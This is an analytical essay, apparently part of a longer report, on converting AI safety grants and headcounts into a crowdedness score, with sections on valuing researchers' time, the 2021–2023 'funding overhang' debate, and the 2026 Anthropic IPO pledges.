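Grant totals leave out volunteers, and headcounts usually do too. An analyst can value volunteers' time at replacement cost (what it would cost to hire someone for the same task) or at the forgone wage (what the volunteer could have earned instead). For example, if a software engineer who earns $150 an hour spends 200 hours a year sorting grant applications that an assistant would sort for $40 an hour, her work is worth $8,000 at replacement cost and $30,000 at her forgone wage. If a student with no other work on offer spends 200 hours on experiments that a contractor would run for $75 an hour, his work is worth $15,000 at replacement cost but almost nothing at his forgone wage.

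Replacement cost is better than the forgone wage for measuring neglectedness, because neglectedness depends on how much work a problem receives, not on how much people sacrifice to do it. The forgone wage belongs in an estimate of what the field costs society. Replacement cost can be hard to estimate for a volunteer with rare skills, though, because there may be nobody else to hire at any listed price.

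Underpaid staff raise the same choice. The researcher in the previous section earns $150,000 at a nonprofit and could earn $400,000 at a technology company. If the nonprofit could replace her for $150,000, that is her replacement cost, and the $250,000 she gives up stays out of the total. If the next candidate would come only for $400,000, her year counts as $400,000. The grant that pays her already includes $150,000 of that, so the analyst should add only the other $250,000.

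Converting headcounts to dollars at actual pay adds $15 million to the total for a hundred nonprofit researchers and $40 million for a hundred equally good company researchers, though both groups do the same amount of work. Using one rate for everyone removes the difference.

One estimate is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. If the average fellowship were three months of full-time work, they would supply 500 to 625 FTEs, about as many as the whole technical list for 2025. A count of organisations' permanent staff would miss most fellows, even though the funding total includes the grants that pay for their programmes.

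### Using only the largest column

80,000 Hours scores a field on its largest column, which avoids most of these difficulties. This rule is exact when the columns overlap completely. For example, if grants pay everyone on the staff list, the grant total already includes the cost of the staff.

With less overlap the rule undercounts, but only by a limited amount. Let A be the larger of two columns in dollars, B the smaller, and O the part that appears in both. The true total is A + B − O, so using A alone makes the score too high by

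2 × log₁₀(1 + (B − O) ÷ A)

Since B is never larger than A, the last fraction is at most 1 and the error is at most 2 × log₁₀ 2, or 0.6 points. With three columns, it is at most 2 × log₁₀ 3, or 0.95. The error reaches these limits only if the columns are equally large and don't overlap. If the staff are worth a fifth as much as the money and none of them are paid from it, the error is 0.16 points.

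Adding the columns when they overlap completely causes an error of the same size in the other direction. The largest column is the better choice when the money pays for more than roughly half of the staff, and addition is better when it pays for fewer. (The exact threshold is between 50% and 59%, depending on how close the two columns are in size.)

The article gives the example of a field with $10 billion a year and 1,000 staff. At the table's rate, the staff are worth 1% of the money, so ignoring them changes the score by less than 0.01. The article's scoring error in the same example is 2 points, over 200 times larger.

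The limit of 0.6 points depends on correct exchange rates. Suppose a field receives $100 million in grants, and 500 other people work on it whose time is worth $500,000 a year each. The table values their time at $50 million, so the rule uses the grants figure and the field scores 6. The true total is $350 million, which scores 4.9, so the rule is off by 1.1 points. The rule can also overcount. A field that spends $50 million in all and employs 1,000 people on low pay gets a 6 from the staff column, although its spending scores 6.6. Neither the rule nor addition counts resources missing from every column, such as unpublished company budgets.

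### A total for AI safety in 2025

For 2025, the money column has about $550 million in grants, which scores 4.5, and the staff column has about 1,100 people, which scores 5.9. The rule therefore gives 4.5.

A fuller total starts from the same grants and corrects them. It counts each company staff member at $600,000 a year, as above, and each government staff member at $300,000, a little less than the $335,000 per person that 80,000 Hours spent in 2024.

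| Step | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Grants in 2025 | | $550 million |
| Remove money that small regranters may have received from other rows | −$10 million | $540 million |
| Spread Coefficient Giving's grants evenly over two years | −$104 million | $436 million |
| Add 135 staff at UK, EU and US government bodies | +$40 million | $476 million |
| Add 110 company staff | +$66 million | $542 million |
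| Or add 378 company staff instead | +$227 million | $703 million |

In the third row, Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending is estimated as 74% of its commitments, the share implied by its own 2024 and 2025 figures. The 378 people in the last row are Olson's 373 plus the 5 at Meta, which she didn't cover. The government staff are those in the field-growth lists at the UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Everyone else on the staff list is left out, on the assumption that grants pay them. But universities pay some of the academics and investors fund some of the start-ups, so the totals are somewhat low.

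The fuller total scores between 4.3 and 4.5, and the rule gives 4.5. Adding all 1,100 staff at $300,000 each to the uncorrected grants would have given $880 million and a score of 4.1. The rule comes close partly by luck, because the unspent part of multi-year grants roughly offsets the cost of the company and government staff it leaves out. The definition of safety work affects the score more than any of this. If Olson's count includes none of Arb Research's 500 post-training staff, adding them at $600,000 each raises the total to about $1 billion, which scores 4.0.

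The $1.8 billion in grants expected for 2026 scores 3.5, or 3.7 if Coefficient Giving again spreads its share over two years. Either score is about one point lower than the score for 2025 grants measured the same way. That drop is larger than any change the rule could cause by ignoring a whole second column.

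## What a safety researcher's year is worth in dollars

The total for 2025 uses estimated costs of $600,000 a year for a safety researcher at an AI company and $300,000 for one in government. These are six and three times the $100,000 in the 80,000 Hours table. Other estimates run from about $50,000 a year to more than $2 million. Analysts base them on employers' budgets, the salaries researchers turn down, the cost of training a newcomer, and what employers say they would give up to keep someone.

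### What it costs to employ someone

Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, gives two budgets for 2026 in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). The smaller is $4.1 million for 12.93 full-time equivalents, or about $317,000 each, and the larger is $5.1 million for 16.02, or about $318,000 each. The extra three people would cost about $324,000 each, close to the average, though the budgets are rounded, so the figure could be anywhere from $290,000 to $360,000. Both budgets also cover programmes and overheads, and the headcount probably includes people who don't do research. If a third of the staff did other jobs, each researcher would cost about $475,000.

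Technical researchers cost more. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they are, advertised a post at $158,000 to $276,000 in spring 2025. By 2026 it was advertising base salaries of $250,000 to $450,000 for *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, with more for exceptional candidates, and $286,000 to $503,000 for *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. The midpoint for research staff in 2026, $350,000, is 61% above the 2025 midpoint, though the posts may not be equivalent. A rise of that size across the field could by itself lower the crowdedness score by up to 0.4 points.

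Salary is only part of the cost. METR matches retirement contributions up to 8% of salary and pays for insurance, commuting and daily meals. In the nonprofit accounts mentioned earlier, total spending was 1.6 to 3.3 times wages. At those ratios, a researcher with a $350,000 salary costs between $560,000 and nearly $1.2 million a year. The higher figure is probably an overestimate, because rent and computing bills don't rise just because salaries do.

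### The salary a researcher turns down

Even a new graduate can give up a lot of pay by choosing a nonprofit. *Meta is hiring entry-level roles that pay up to $290,000 a year* (Burleigh, 2025) describes jobs that required little experience. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives rough figures for AI researchers' annual pay, from about $50,000 for a postdoc to over $30 million for a superstar at a leading AI company. Most of the superstars' colleagues earn around $1 million.

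The top of that range is 600 times the bottom, a difference of 5.6 points on the crowdedness scale. A total based on forgone pay would therefore depend mostly on where researchers could otherwise work, and very little on how much research they do.

A few people can also dominate the sum. If ten of 1,000 safety researchers could earn $30 million a year elsewhere and the other 990 could earn $300,000, their forgone salaries come to $597 million, and the ten account for half of that. Nobody can check such a figure, because most of these people never applied for the other job, and some would not have got it.

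The pay a researcher gives up to work on safety is still some evidence of ability, since companies presumably pay more to people they expect to achieve more. But what makes someone valuable to a company selling AI products may be of little use in safety research. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI labs, which suggests that its staff give up less pay than staff at most nonprofits, although base salary excludes the shares that companies often give employees.

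### The price of training one more

*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports how a blogger's readers with experience in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, valued various things that money could buy. Because a dollar means different things to people who manage different sums, the survey measured value in additional technical researchers graduating from a programme such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. The blogger excluded 11 of the 61 replies, mostly from people who had failed a comprehension question. The median respondent considered $1 million in the hands of a good grantmaker to be worth eight such researchers, or $125,000 each.

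A commenter from MATS replied that the blogger's rounded figure of $100,000 was four to five times the actual cost of adding one person to a cohort, which puts that cost at $20,000 to $25,000. If half of the graduates stay in the field for five years, a $25,000 place produces an average of two and a half years of work, at $10,000 per year. Even if only one in ten stays, training adds $50,000 to the cost of each year of work, which is well below what the employer spends.

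Another commenter pointed out that the cost of a place excludes earlier investment, since most participants have already spent dozens or hundreds of hours reading or have taken part in other programmes that somebody had to fund. The commenter also argued that the last person admitted is usually weaker than the typical graduate, whom the survey asked about. MATS replied that mentors choose people by their own criteria and seldom compete for the same candidates, so an extra place sometimes allows the programme to take on an extra mentor. By that reasoning, the last person admitted might be worth somewhat less than the typical graduate, but not by enough to change a ratio of four or five.

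The $125,000 is also hard to convert into a yearly value. Respondents seem to have been valuing the creation of a new researcher, which suggests a whole career, and one commenter asked whether that was the intention. Spread over 20 years, it is only $6,250 a year. A figure that low makes sense only as the researcher's value minus her pay, which means the median respondent thought a new researcher was worth slightly more than she costs.

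### What employers would give up to keep a hire

Most of the evidence on employers' willingness to pay comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) had 38 respondents, most of them leaders at 17 organisations. They imagined that a typical recent hire had been unavailable to every employer, including their own, for a further three years, and named the payment that would have exactly made up for this. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) had 37 respondents, who instead imagined that the hire had to stop working for any employer for the next three years.

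| Hire | Median for three years | Mean for three years | Median per year | Mean per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior, 2017 | $0.25 million | $1.2 million | $83,000 | $400,000 |
| Junior, 2018 | $0.45 million | $1.05 million | $150,000 | $350,000 |
| Senior, 2017 | $1.0 million | $7.6 million | $333,000 | $2.5 million |
| Senior, 2018 | $3.0 million | $7.4 million | $1.0 million | $2.5 million |

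The means are much higher than the medians because some people gave very large figures. In 2018, nine of the 27 people who valued a senior hire said $10 million or more, while a tenth of them said $380,000 or less. In 2017, one outlier raised the senior mean from $3.6 million to $7.6 million, which 80,000 Hours later restated as $8.2 million. The senior median tripled between the two rounds, but with about 25 answers each time, that could easily be chance.

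Few of these hires were safety researchers. In 2018, typical junior roles were research assistant, events organiser, administrator and web developer, and senior roles included chief executive. Only five of the 37 respondents came from organisations focused mainly on AI. The others worked on subjects such as animal welfare, global health and the movement itself.

One question in 2018 did concern AI safety. It asked how much Open Philanthropy should pay to immediately add to the community someone who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million, 20 times the $125,000 in the blogger's survey, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were $350,000 and $8.2 million. Few newcomers could get a job at any of those three places, which probably explains some of the gap, but it's hard to believe it explains all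 of it.

The $2.5 million covers a whole career, so the value of one year depends on how heavily later years are discounted. Spread evenly over 20 years, it comes to $125,000 a year. But the same survey also asked how long a delay would make two new people only as valuable as one now, and the median answer was two years. That implies a discount rate of 41% a year, since 1.41 squared is about 2. At that rate, the first year accounts for 29% of the value of a 20-year career, or about $730,000. The $2.5 million answer is consistent with either figure, and 80,000 Hours had serious concerns about the discount question too.

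Dividing the three-year figures by three causes a similar but smaller problem. At a discount rate of 41% a year, the first year makes up 45% of the total instead of a third.

It is also unclear whether respondents deducted the salary the employer would save. If they did, and a junior hire cost $100,000 a year, the 2018 median means her work was worth $250,000 a year, not $150,000.

### Why the same employers hired slowly

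Critics on the EA Forum argued that these figures contradicted how organisations actually hired. If a junior hire was worth hundreds of thousands of dollars and a senior one millions, organisations should have been hiring as fast as they could, but they grew gradually and turned away applicants who looked qualified.

*Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (80000_Hours, 2018) was a reply from 80,000 Hours' forum account, which pointed out that the question was about people the organisation had already found, trained and come to trust. A manager considering a new search has to repeat that work and may end up with someone unsuitable. Suppose a good hire is worth $450,000 beyond her salary, half of new hires turn out well, the rest are worth nothing, and each search and training period takes $200,000 of senior staff time. The expected gain from starting a search is $225,000 minus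 $200,000, or $25,000. The organisation would therefore pay a lot to keep a good hire, even though it expects to gain little from looking for another.

Most of the organisations were also small, with fewer than 30 people, and could absorb only a few newcomers a year. Managers with a fixed number of places to fill care a great deal about who fills them. 80,000 Hours' *why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) illustrates this with three candidates who would each take up $100,000 of a manager's time a year and produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000. Subtracting the manager's time leaves $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate produces 36% more than the next one but is worth five times as much to the employer.

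One critic accepted that hiring was expensive but thought this weakened the numbers further. The critic argued that an organisation must still train a new hire and learn to trust her after offering her a job, whereas a donation doesn't require this, so the figures are too high for anyone comparing a new job with earning money to donate. The person who wrote the survey question replied that a donation requires the same work if the organisation spends it on hiring. The critic doubted that it would, since these organisations were already growing as fast as they thought they could. The critic seems right on that point, because 80,000 Hours had itself given limited growth as a reason for slow hiring.

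The question's author explained that they asked about existing staff because leaders could judge them more reliably than they could remember their first impressions or predict how a future search would go. But the author concluded that this framing was "probably a mistake", because the value of a past hire and the value of seeking a new one differ more than most readers realised.

The figures may also be high because an employer with plenty of money gains little from another donation. Its leader could in principle pass the money to a group that needs it more, but 80,000 Hours doubted that respondents had considered this when asked about their own organisation.

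In 2017 80,000 Hours asked some respondents who had money but no candidates why they didn't raise pay. One thought that 50% higher salaries might increase hiring by about 10% and total costs by about 30%, since existing staff would have to get the same increase. Each additional employee would then cost about three times the average, though the respondent added that existing staff might also become 5–10% more productive. Others mentioned limits on what their institution could pay, or resentment among long-serving staff, and one said that the people they needed "just don't really exist".

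80,000 Hours thought the answers might also be wrong, because most people seemed to have spent only a couple of minutes on them. Some may be too high, since losing a colleague is much easier to picture than the good a manager could do with the time and money her departure would free up, and leaders may want their teams to look valuable. But some people may have given lower figures for fear of discouraging donors, and a quick guess can overlook the chance that a junior employee becomes a manager in five years. 80,000 Hours concluded that a recent hire was plausibly worth more than a six-figure donation each year but advised against using the exact numbers.

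To check whether one employee could be worth millions, 80,000 Hours considered GiveWell, a charity evaluator that then had about 25 employees and directed about $100 million a year to charities. That is $4 million a year per employee, so someone who made the recommendations a few per cent better could be worth millions over three years. Nobody can check a safety laboratory leader's answer this way, because a laboratory has no figure comparable to the amount GiveWell directs.

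### Later estimates

In 2019, 80,000 Hours proposed a replacement question. In it, a genie offers a manager a choice between a sum of money for whichever organisations the manager thinks could use it best, and an applicant who is better than the next best one by as much as the manager's last hire appeared to be before being hired.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of leaders in effective altruism, about applicants in a typical hiring round. On average, respondents would have needed $272,222 to leave a junior post empty and $1.45 million to leave a senior post empty. They would have needed $88,737 and $455,278, respectively, to hire their second choice instead of their first. The second choice would therefore provide about two thirds of the value of the first.

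These figures are far below the means of over $1 million and $7 million in the earlier surveys. Rethink Priorities pointed out that those surveys asked about losing an existing employee for three years, during which she couldn't work for anyone else. The new question didn't say how long the post would stay empty. If respondents assumed three years, the averages come to about $91,000 a year for a junior hire and $483,000 for a senior one. If they assumed one year, the annual values are three times as high.

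The same respondents valued a new member of the community with the lifetime impact of a typical junior hire at $2.04 million on average, and a senior one at $7.3 million. Rethink Priorities inferred that a project would seem to justify a $2 million annual budget if it brought in one such junior person a year who would not otherwise have joined. A MATS place costs $20,000 to $25,000. Even if only one $25,000 place in ten produced a person who would not otherwise have entered the field, each additional person would cost $250,000, about an eighth of the $2.04 million valuation. Either training is extremely cost-effective and donors have neglected it, or the respondents' valuations are several times too high.

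Some respondents doubted the answers. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and several said afterwards that they had felt rushed, particularly on the value of hires. One of the surveyors replied that similar questions had produced very high figures for years, however they were phrased. The surveyor guessed that if the figures were misleading, the likelier cause was social desirability, the wish to give answers that look good.

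In *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd guessed that the labour of each active member of the movement was worth $50,000 to $500,000 a year, and warned that the article's figures were mostly off the top of his head. Assuming 20 more years of work, that gave $1 million to $10 million per person. His central estimate for all 7,400 active members was about $20 billion, or about $135,000 a year each. In a separate example, he assumed that employing one person cost $100,000. He was comparing the value of labour with the money donors had committed, and a tenfold range was enough for that.

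### One thousand researchers at each rate

The table applies these rates to 1,000 full-time researchers and leaves out all other spending.

| Rate | One year | 1,000 researchers | Crowdedness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone, at $25,000 for 2.5 years of work | $10,000 | $10 million | 8.0 |
| Todd's low guess | $50,000 | $50 million | 6.6 |
| Rate in the 80,000 Hours table | $100,000 | $100 million | 6.0 |
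| Junior hire, 2018 median | $150,000 | $150 million | 5.6 |
| Full cost at Forethought, 2026 | $317,000 | $317 million | 5.0 |
| Todd's high guess | $500,000 | $500 million | 4.6 |
| Full cost at METR's 2026 midpoint, with overheads | $560,000 | $560 million | 4.5 |
| Forgone salary at a leading AI company | $1 million | $1 billion | 4.0 |
| Senior hire, 2018 median | $1 million | $1 billion | 4.0 |
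| Senior hire, 2018 mean | $2.5 million | $2.5 billion | 3.2 |

Training alone is too small a part of the cost to be a plausible rate. The other rates differ by a factor of 50, or 3.4 points. A real field would include both junior and senior researchers. With 800 junior and 200 senior, the 2018 medians give $320 million and the 2018 means about $770 million. The medians almost match Forethought's full cost, but only by coincidence, because few of the hires in the survey were researchers and the prices are eight years apart.

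Full cost is the best of these rates for a neglectedness estimate. The estimate compares a donor's extra dollars with the field's total, so the total should value researchers at what a donor would pay to hire them. At $317,000 per researcher, a gift that hires one more adds 0.1% to the total. If the analyst instead values researchers at $1 million, the same gift appears to add 0.03%, and the field looks three times as crowded to a donor.

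The analyst could repair this by counting the new researcher as $1 million too. But then the same rate is on both sides of the division and cancels out, so the survey figure has no effect unless the total includes something besides labour. Suppose the field also spends $100 million on computing that the $317,000 doesn't cover. With researchers valued at full cost, one more researcher adds 0.076% to the total and another $100,000 of computing adds 0.024%. With researchers valued at $1 million, those figures become 0.091% and 0.009%. A high value for researchers therefore makes little difference to the case for hiring another one, but it makes extra computing look much less significant. An analyst should use a survey figure this way only if confident that a year of research contributes as much as $1 million of computing, which these surveys didn't cover.

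Full cost also has a weakness when fields pay differently. If AI safety pays $560,000 per researcher and another field pays $100,000, the same 1,000 people score 4.5 in AI safety and 6 in the other field. This difference matters to a donor, because the same gift hires fewer people in AI safety. The number of people is a better comparison for someone deciding where to work, since they would add one researcher to either field whatever the salary.

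## The "funding overhang" of 2021 to 2023 and its return

A rate such as $317,000 for a researcher's year describes the market at one time. Analysts who keep using it assume that money and people stay in roughly the same proportion. In effective altruism, which has supplied much of AI safety's money and many of its people, that proportion changed sharply more than once in a few years. Up to 2021, donors' commitments grew much faster than the number of members. People began to describe a "funding overhang", meaning that donors had committed more money than the available people and projects could use well. By the end of 2022, probably more than half of that money was gone. By late 2026, there was again more money than the field seemed able to spend.

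### $46 billion and 7,400 people

In July 2021, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that donors had committed about $46.1 billion to effective altruism. This was the present value of everything he expected them to give, not a yearly budget. Good Ventures accounted for $22.5 billion, which was 90% of Forbes's estimate of Dustin Moskovitz's wealth. The founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, accounted for another $16.5 billion. Investors had just valued FTX at $18 billion, and its best-known founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he meant to donate most of his money. Other donors accounted for the remaining $7.1 billion. Todd warned that the total could easily be wrong by $10 billion.

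He compared this money with about 7,400 active members, a figure based on the movement's own survey. Commitments had grown about 4.6-fold since 2015, but spending only 2.6-fold, to roughly $420 million a year. Donors were spending about 1% of the committed money each year, while the median leader at a 2020 meeting thought they should spend 3%.

These figures cover every cause the movement supported, including malaria and animal welfare. Todd saw the overhang mainly in work on the long-term future and on building the movement itself, and less clearly in global health. Money was especially hard to spend on AI safety because the field had no established research community. Biosecurity had one, so donors could pay conventional specialists even if few members of the movement worked on the subject.

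To show how the surplus had grown, Todd used round numbers that he called "semi-made-up". With F for committed money and N for people:

surplus = 2% × F − 30% × N × $100,000

The 2% is what a fund can pay out each year without shrinking, after inflation. The 30% is the share of people the movement's donors would employ, and $100,000 is the yearly cost of employing one of them.

| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
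| Committed money | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| People | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Income at 2% | $200 million | $1,000 million |
| Cost of employing 30% of the people | $75 million | $225 million |
| Surplus per year | $125 million | $775 million |

The number of people tripled and the money grew fivefold, but the surplus grew more than sixfold. A surplus is a difference between two larger numbers, so it is very sensitive to both. Todd noted that donors who planned to spend everything within 30 years could withdraw up to 4% a year, which would raise the 2021 surplus to $1,775 million. A higher cost per person would reduce the 2021 surplus, to $287 million at $317,000 each and to zero at about $444,000.

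Todd also compared the money with the value of members' future work. He guessed that each member's work was worth $50,000 to $500,000 a year, which over 20 years came to $7.4 billion to $74 billion for all members. His central figure of $20 billion was less than half of the committed money. He thought this was the reverse of the wider economy, where people's skills are usually worth more than physical capital.

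However, Todd's range for the value of the labor includes $46.1 billion, the amount of money. The two are equal if a year of work is worth $311,000, so on this measure there was an overhang only if a year was worth less. An overhang also raises the value of a year of work, because employers with plenty of money will give up more of it for a good person. Todd wrote that he would typically rather find one well-suited person to devise, run or evaluate large projects than a donor giving $3 million a year, and often rather than one giving $10 million. Even $3 million is thirty times the $100,000 in his illustration. At $3 million a year for 20 years, fewer than 800 such people would be worth more than the $46.1 billion.

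### Todd and Cotton-Barratt on the word "overhang"

By July 2022, technology shares and cryptocurrencies had fallen, and the excess of money seemed to be gone. In *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'*, Todd (2022) rejected the term, which he had helped to popularise. He objected that "overhang" implies that there is a correct amount of money and that a field can have more than that. In his view, more money is always useful, but each extra dollar does less good than the one before.

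He preferred to talk about the funding bar. In principle, donors could rank every opportunity of the coming decades by cost-effectiveness and pay for them from the top until the money ran out. The bar is the cost-effectiveness of the last grant. It falls when new donors appear or share prices rise, and it rises after a market crash or when somebody finds better projects.

Todd had figures for how cost-effective a global health charity had to be to get funded. The last charity that GiveWell funded was about 10 times as cost-effective as giving cash to poor people in 2015, 7 times in 2021 and 8 times in 2022. He had only a rough sense of the threshold for work on the long-term future, perhaps 10 units in 2015, 2 at the low point and 3 by mid-2022.

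The bar measures what an employer's next dollar would achieve, so a change in the bar changes how much the employer is willing to pay. If a researcher always achieved the same amount and her year was worth $100,000 in 2015, Todd's rough numbers make it worth $500,000 at the low point and about $333,000 in mid-2022. The rise to $500,000 would move the crowdedness score by 1.4 points without any change in her work. In global health the corresponding values are $143,000 and $125,000, so a fixed rate of $100,000 was a fairly good approximation there but a bad one in the other cause. Todd thought that a twofold change in the bar seldom matters to a decision but that a change of five or ten times often does.

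A reader of the article who knew how health agencies set priorities thought a real overhang was possible. New Zealand's medicines agency ranks drugs by cost-effectiveness and funds them from the top until the budget runs out. The reader argued that any money left after funding every drug on the list would be an overhang. Todd answered that a funder can always move on to less effective projects. The reader replied that the list contains only projects somebody has evaluated, so the sensible next step would be to pay for more evaluation. That reply seems right for AI safety, where somebody has to find and assess a project before a donor can fund it.

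Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *What I mean by "funding overhang"*, defended the term on the same day. He pictured a flow of people with projects, a flow of money, and some process that matches them. When the flows are roughly equal, more of either produces more work. In a labor overhang, which he thought common in academic fields, qualified people far outnumber funded places. More candidates then improve the quality of the work but hardly change the number employed. More money employs more people but raises output by a smaller proportion, since the best candidates would have found places anyway.

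Cotton-Barratt describes a funding overhang as a state in which funders can't find projects for most of the money they offer, so they save it or use it elsewhere. More money can raise salaries but adds few people, whereas more good people increase the amount of work done because they can get funding without displacing anyone. He thought work on the long-term future had been in this state for about three years.

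In an exchange with Todd, Cotton-Barratt argued that donations still had substantial value. He thought a dollar did close to nothing to get more work done now, but donors could save it until more people were available. He also thought that small donors could sometimes spot good projects that large funders missed, and that some kinds of work could use more money even if hiring researchers could not.

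Another reader pointed out that an overhang exists only relative to a standard of quality, since people below an employer's standard do nothing to reduce it. Cotton-Barratt agreed, adding that the standard had a lot to do with how well people knew the field.

Todd agreed that "overhang" described something real but preferred to say that the field was "less funding constrained". The bar is the better guide for donors who can wait, because it compares grants across years. Cotton-Barratt's picture is more useful for measuring effort in a single year, since unspent money pays for no work that year. An analyst who added the $46.1 billion, or even its 2% income, to a resource total for 2021 would have counted work that nobody was doing.

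### After FTX

In 2021, Todd expected the overhang to last at least five more years. He also warned that a crash in technology shares and cryptocurrencies was fairly likely in the short term, and that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value. By July 2022, Open Philanthropy's assets had fallen by about 40%, and GiveWell no longer expected to have enough money for all the cost-effective opportunities it found. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022.

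80,000 Hours' total falls to $20.6 billion after subtracting FTX's $16.5 billion and 40% of Good Ventures' $22.5 billion. This is rough, because the 40% fall may have started from a higher peak than the July 2021 value, and other donors lost money too. At 2% a year, the remaining fund provides $412 million. Employing 30% of 7,400 people at $100,000 each costs $222 million, so Todd's formula still gives a surplus of $190 million. The same calculation gives a surplus of $700 million for July 2021.

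The formula counts only wages, but donors also paid for bed nets, offices and everything else. Todd estimated that their total spending was already about $420 million a year, slightly more than the $412 million of income. The $20.6 billion also almost equals his central estimate of $20 billion for the value of all members' future work. On both measures, the overhang had more or less disappeared in about sixteen months.

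In August 2023, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund announced that it and a sister fund were unusually short of money. The Long-Term Future Fund depends on donations, so a foundation's billions help it only if that foundation decides to give. The fund also had too few managers to assess applications, partly because they tended to leave quickly. A single total for the movement could not show either shortage.

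The number of people in the field adjusted more slowly than its funding. One person recalled that grants from FTX's founders may have doubled AI safety funding for a few months, and that many people left their jobs to start safety organisations. When the grants stopped, funding fell back to roughly its old level but many more people needed it, so the bar for getting funded rose well above where it had been. The same person guessed that perhaps hundreds had made career sacrifices that made sense only with FTX's money. In July 2022, four months before FTX's bankruptcy, Todd had responded to criticism by saying he didn't think the idea of a funding overhang had led people into the wrong careers.

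### Anthropic's shares

AI safety grants are expected to total $1.8 billion in 2026, more than three times the 2025 total, but the new overhang comes from a much larger sum that donors have not yet given. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a share worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. In February, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, the same pledges were worth about $38 billion.

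The value still changes quickly. According to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, the shares started at $83, fell to $73.85 on 25 November and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December. Between those two dates, the value of the founders' pledges rose from about $100 billion to about $165 billion, an increase larger than everything Todd counted in 2021. The pledges are also voluntary, as the Swedish business site Dagens PS noted in *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, so the founders can withdraw them.

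Anthropic and its employees may give more. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports a TechCrunch estimate made when the shares were at about $95. The total is about $80 billion in a company fund, $23 billion in employee pledges and $53 billion that the company would add to match the pledges. It apparently excludes the founders' pledges, since they alone are several times the $23 billion. The company fund is meant to increase AI's benefits to humanity, and its first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers, so only part of this money is likely to count as safety funding.

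Very little of it was available in 2026. KSL reported that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some may then put them into donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors recommend grants later and have no legal deadline for paying out. None of these sums belongs in a 2026 total, for the same reason that Todd's $46.1 billion didn't belong in a total for 2021.

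The founders' pledges could create a large new overhang. At Todd's 2%, $112 billion yields $2.24 billion a year. Employing the roughly 1,100 people in the 2025 staff count would cost about $350 million at $317,000 each, so a sixth of that income would pay for the whole field. As with FTX, though, the money depends on the share price of a single company, and Todd's warning that large sales by the founders could crash the price applies here too.

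### Too few grantmakers and mentors

Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants full time in March 2026. If they handle the whole $1.8 billion, each is responsible for $30 million to $60 million a year on average. One former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving said the organization had regularly rejected or delayed proposals that were plausibly good enough, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them.

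Coefficient Giving's hiring provides better evidence. Its technical safety team tripled in size over about a year, and the team's grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to $140 million in 2025. The team judged that its grants achieved about as much per dollar as before. If good projects had been scarce, the extra staff should have run into weaker ones. But the team was assessing its own grants, most of which were too recent to have shown results, and it was trying to recruit more grantmakers at the time.

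The shortage applies mainly to grants that require a grantmaker's judgement, which prizes rely on less. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a private crewed spaceflight, and 26 teams spent more than $100 million trying to win it. But a prize needs a goal that judges can check, and much of AI safety has no goals as definite as reaching space twice in two weeks.

Research organisations have a similar problem with supervision. MATS Research, which runs the training programme discussed in the previous section, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that technical organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, even when they have the money to hire. Each one can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of work suffers. Organisations therefore choose people who need little supervision, and rely heavily on recommendations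 from colleagues they trust. Some larger organisations had room for more people, but internal headcount limits prevented them from hiring.

AI tools may make this worse. Interviewees told MATS Research that senior engineers get much more out of coding agents than juniors do, because seniors notice badly designed code, while juniors often accept code that somebody has to rewrite later. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

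The interviews were not a quantitative survey, and MATS, which was also asking for donations, chose the organisations itself. But its finding that the field can't absorb the junior people it already has is more credible because it is awkward for a training programme to publish.

The field probably has too few supervisors for the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish research fellowships in 2026. If a fifth of the 604 technical staff counted in 2025 could supervise newcomers, and each took on three a year, they would have places for about 360. The true number of places could be several times higher and still be too low, although some fellows won't need one because they will join AI companies or return to university.

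In Cotton-Barratt's terms, AI safety in 2026 therefore has a funding overhang for senior researchers and grantmakers and a labor overhang for juniors. An extra $1 million might do little to produce another experienced mentor this year, and an extra junior researcher might find no one to work for. Converting at a fixed rate of $317,000 per full-time equivalent counts the mentor and the junior researcher as equal resources, regardless of which is in short supply.

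### Dollars and people, year by year

The next table shows how far the crowdedness score would have moved in each period if an analyst had counted only money or only people. A fall means that the field looks more crowded. The first two rows use Todd's estimates for the whole movement, so only the changes in the score matter, not its level. The last row covers AI safety and assumes that staff numbers grew in 2026 at the 2022 to 2025 average of about 40% a year.

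| Period | Money | Change in score | People | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to July 2021 | commitments up 4.6-fold | −1.3 | up about 3-fold | −0.9 |
| July 2021 to end of 2022 | commitments down 55% | +0.7 | unchanged if nobody left | 0 |
| 2025 to 2026 | grants up 3.3-fold | −1.0 | up 1.4-fold | −0.3 |

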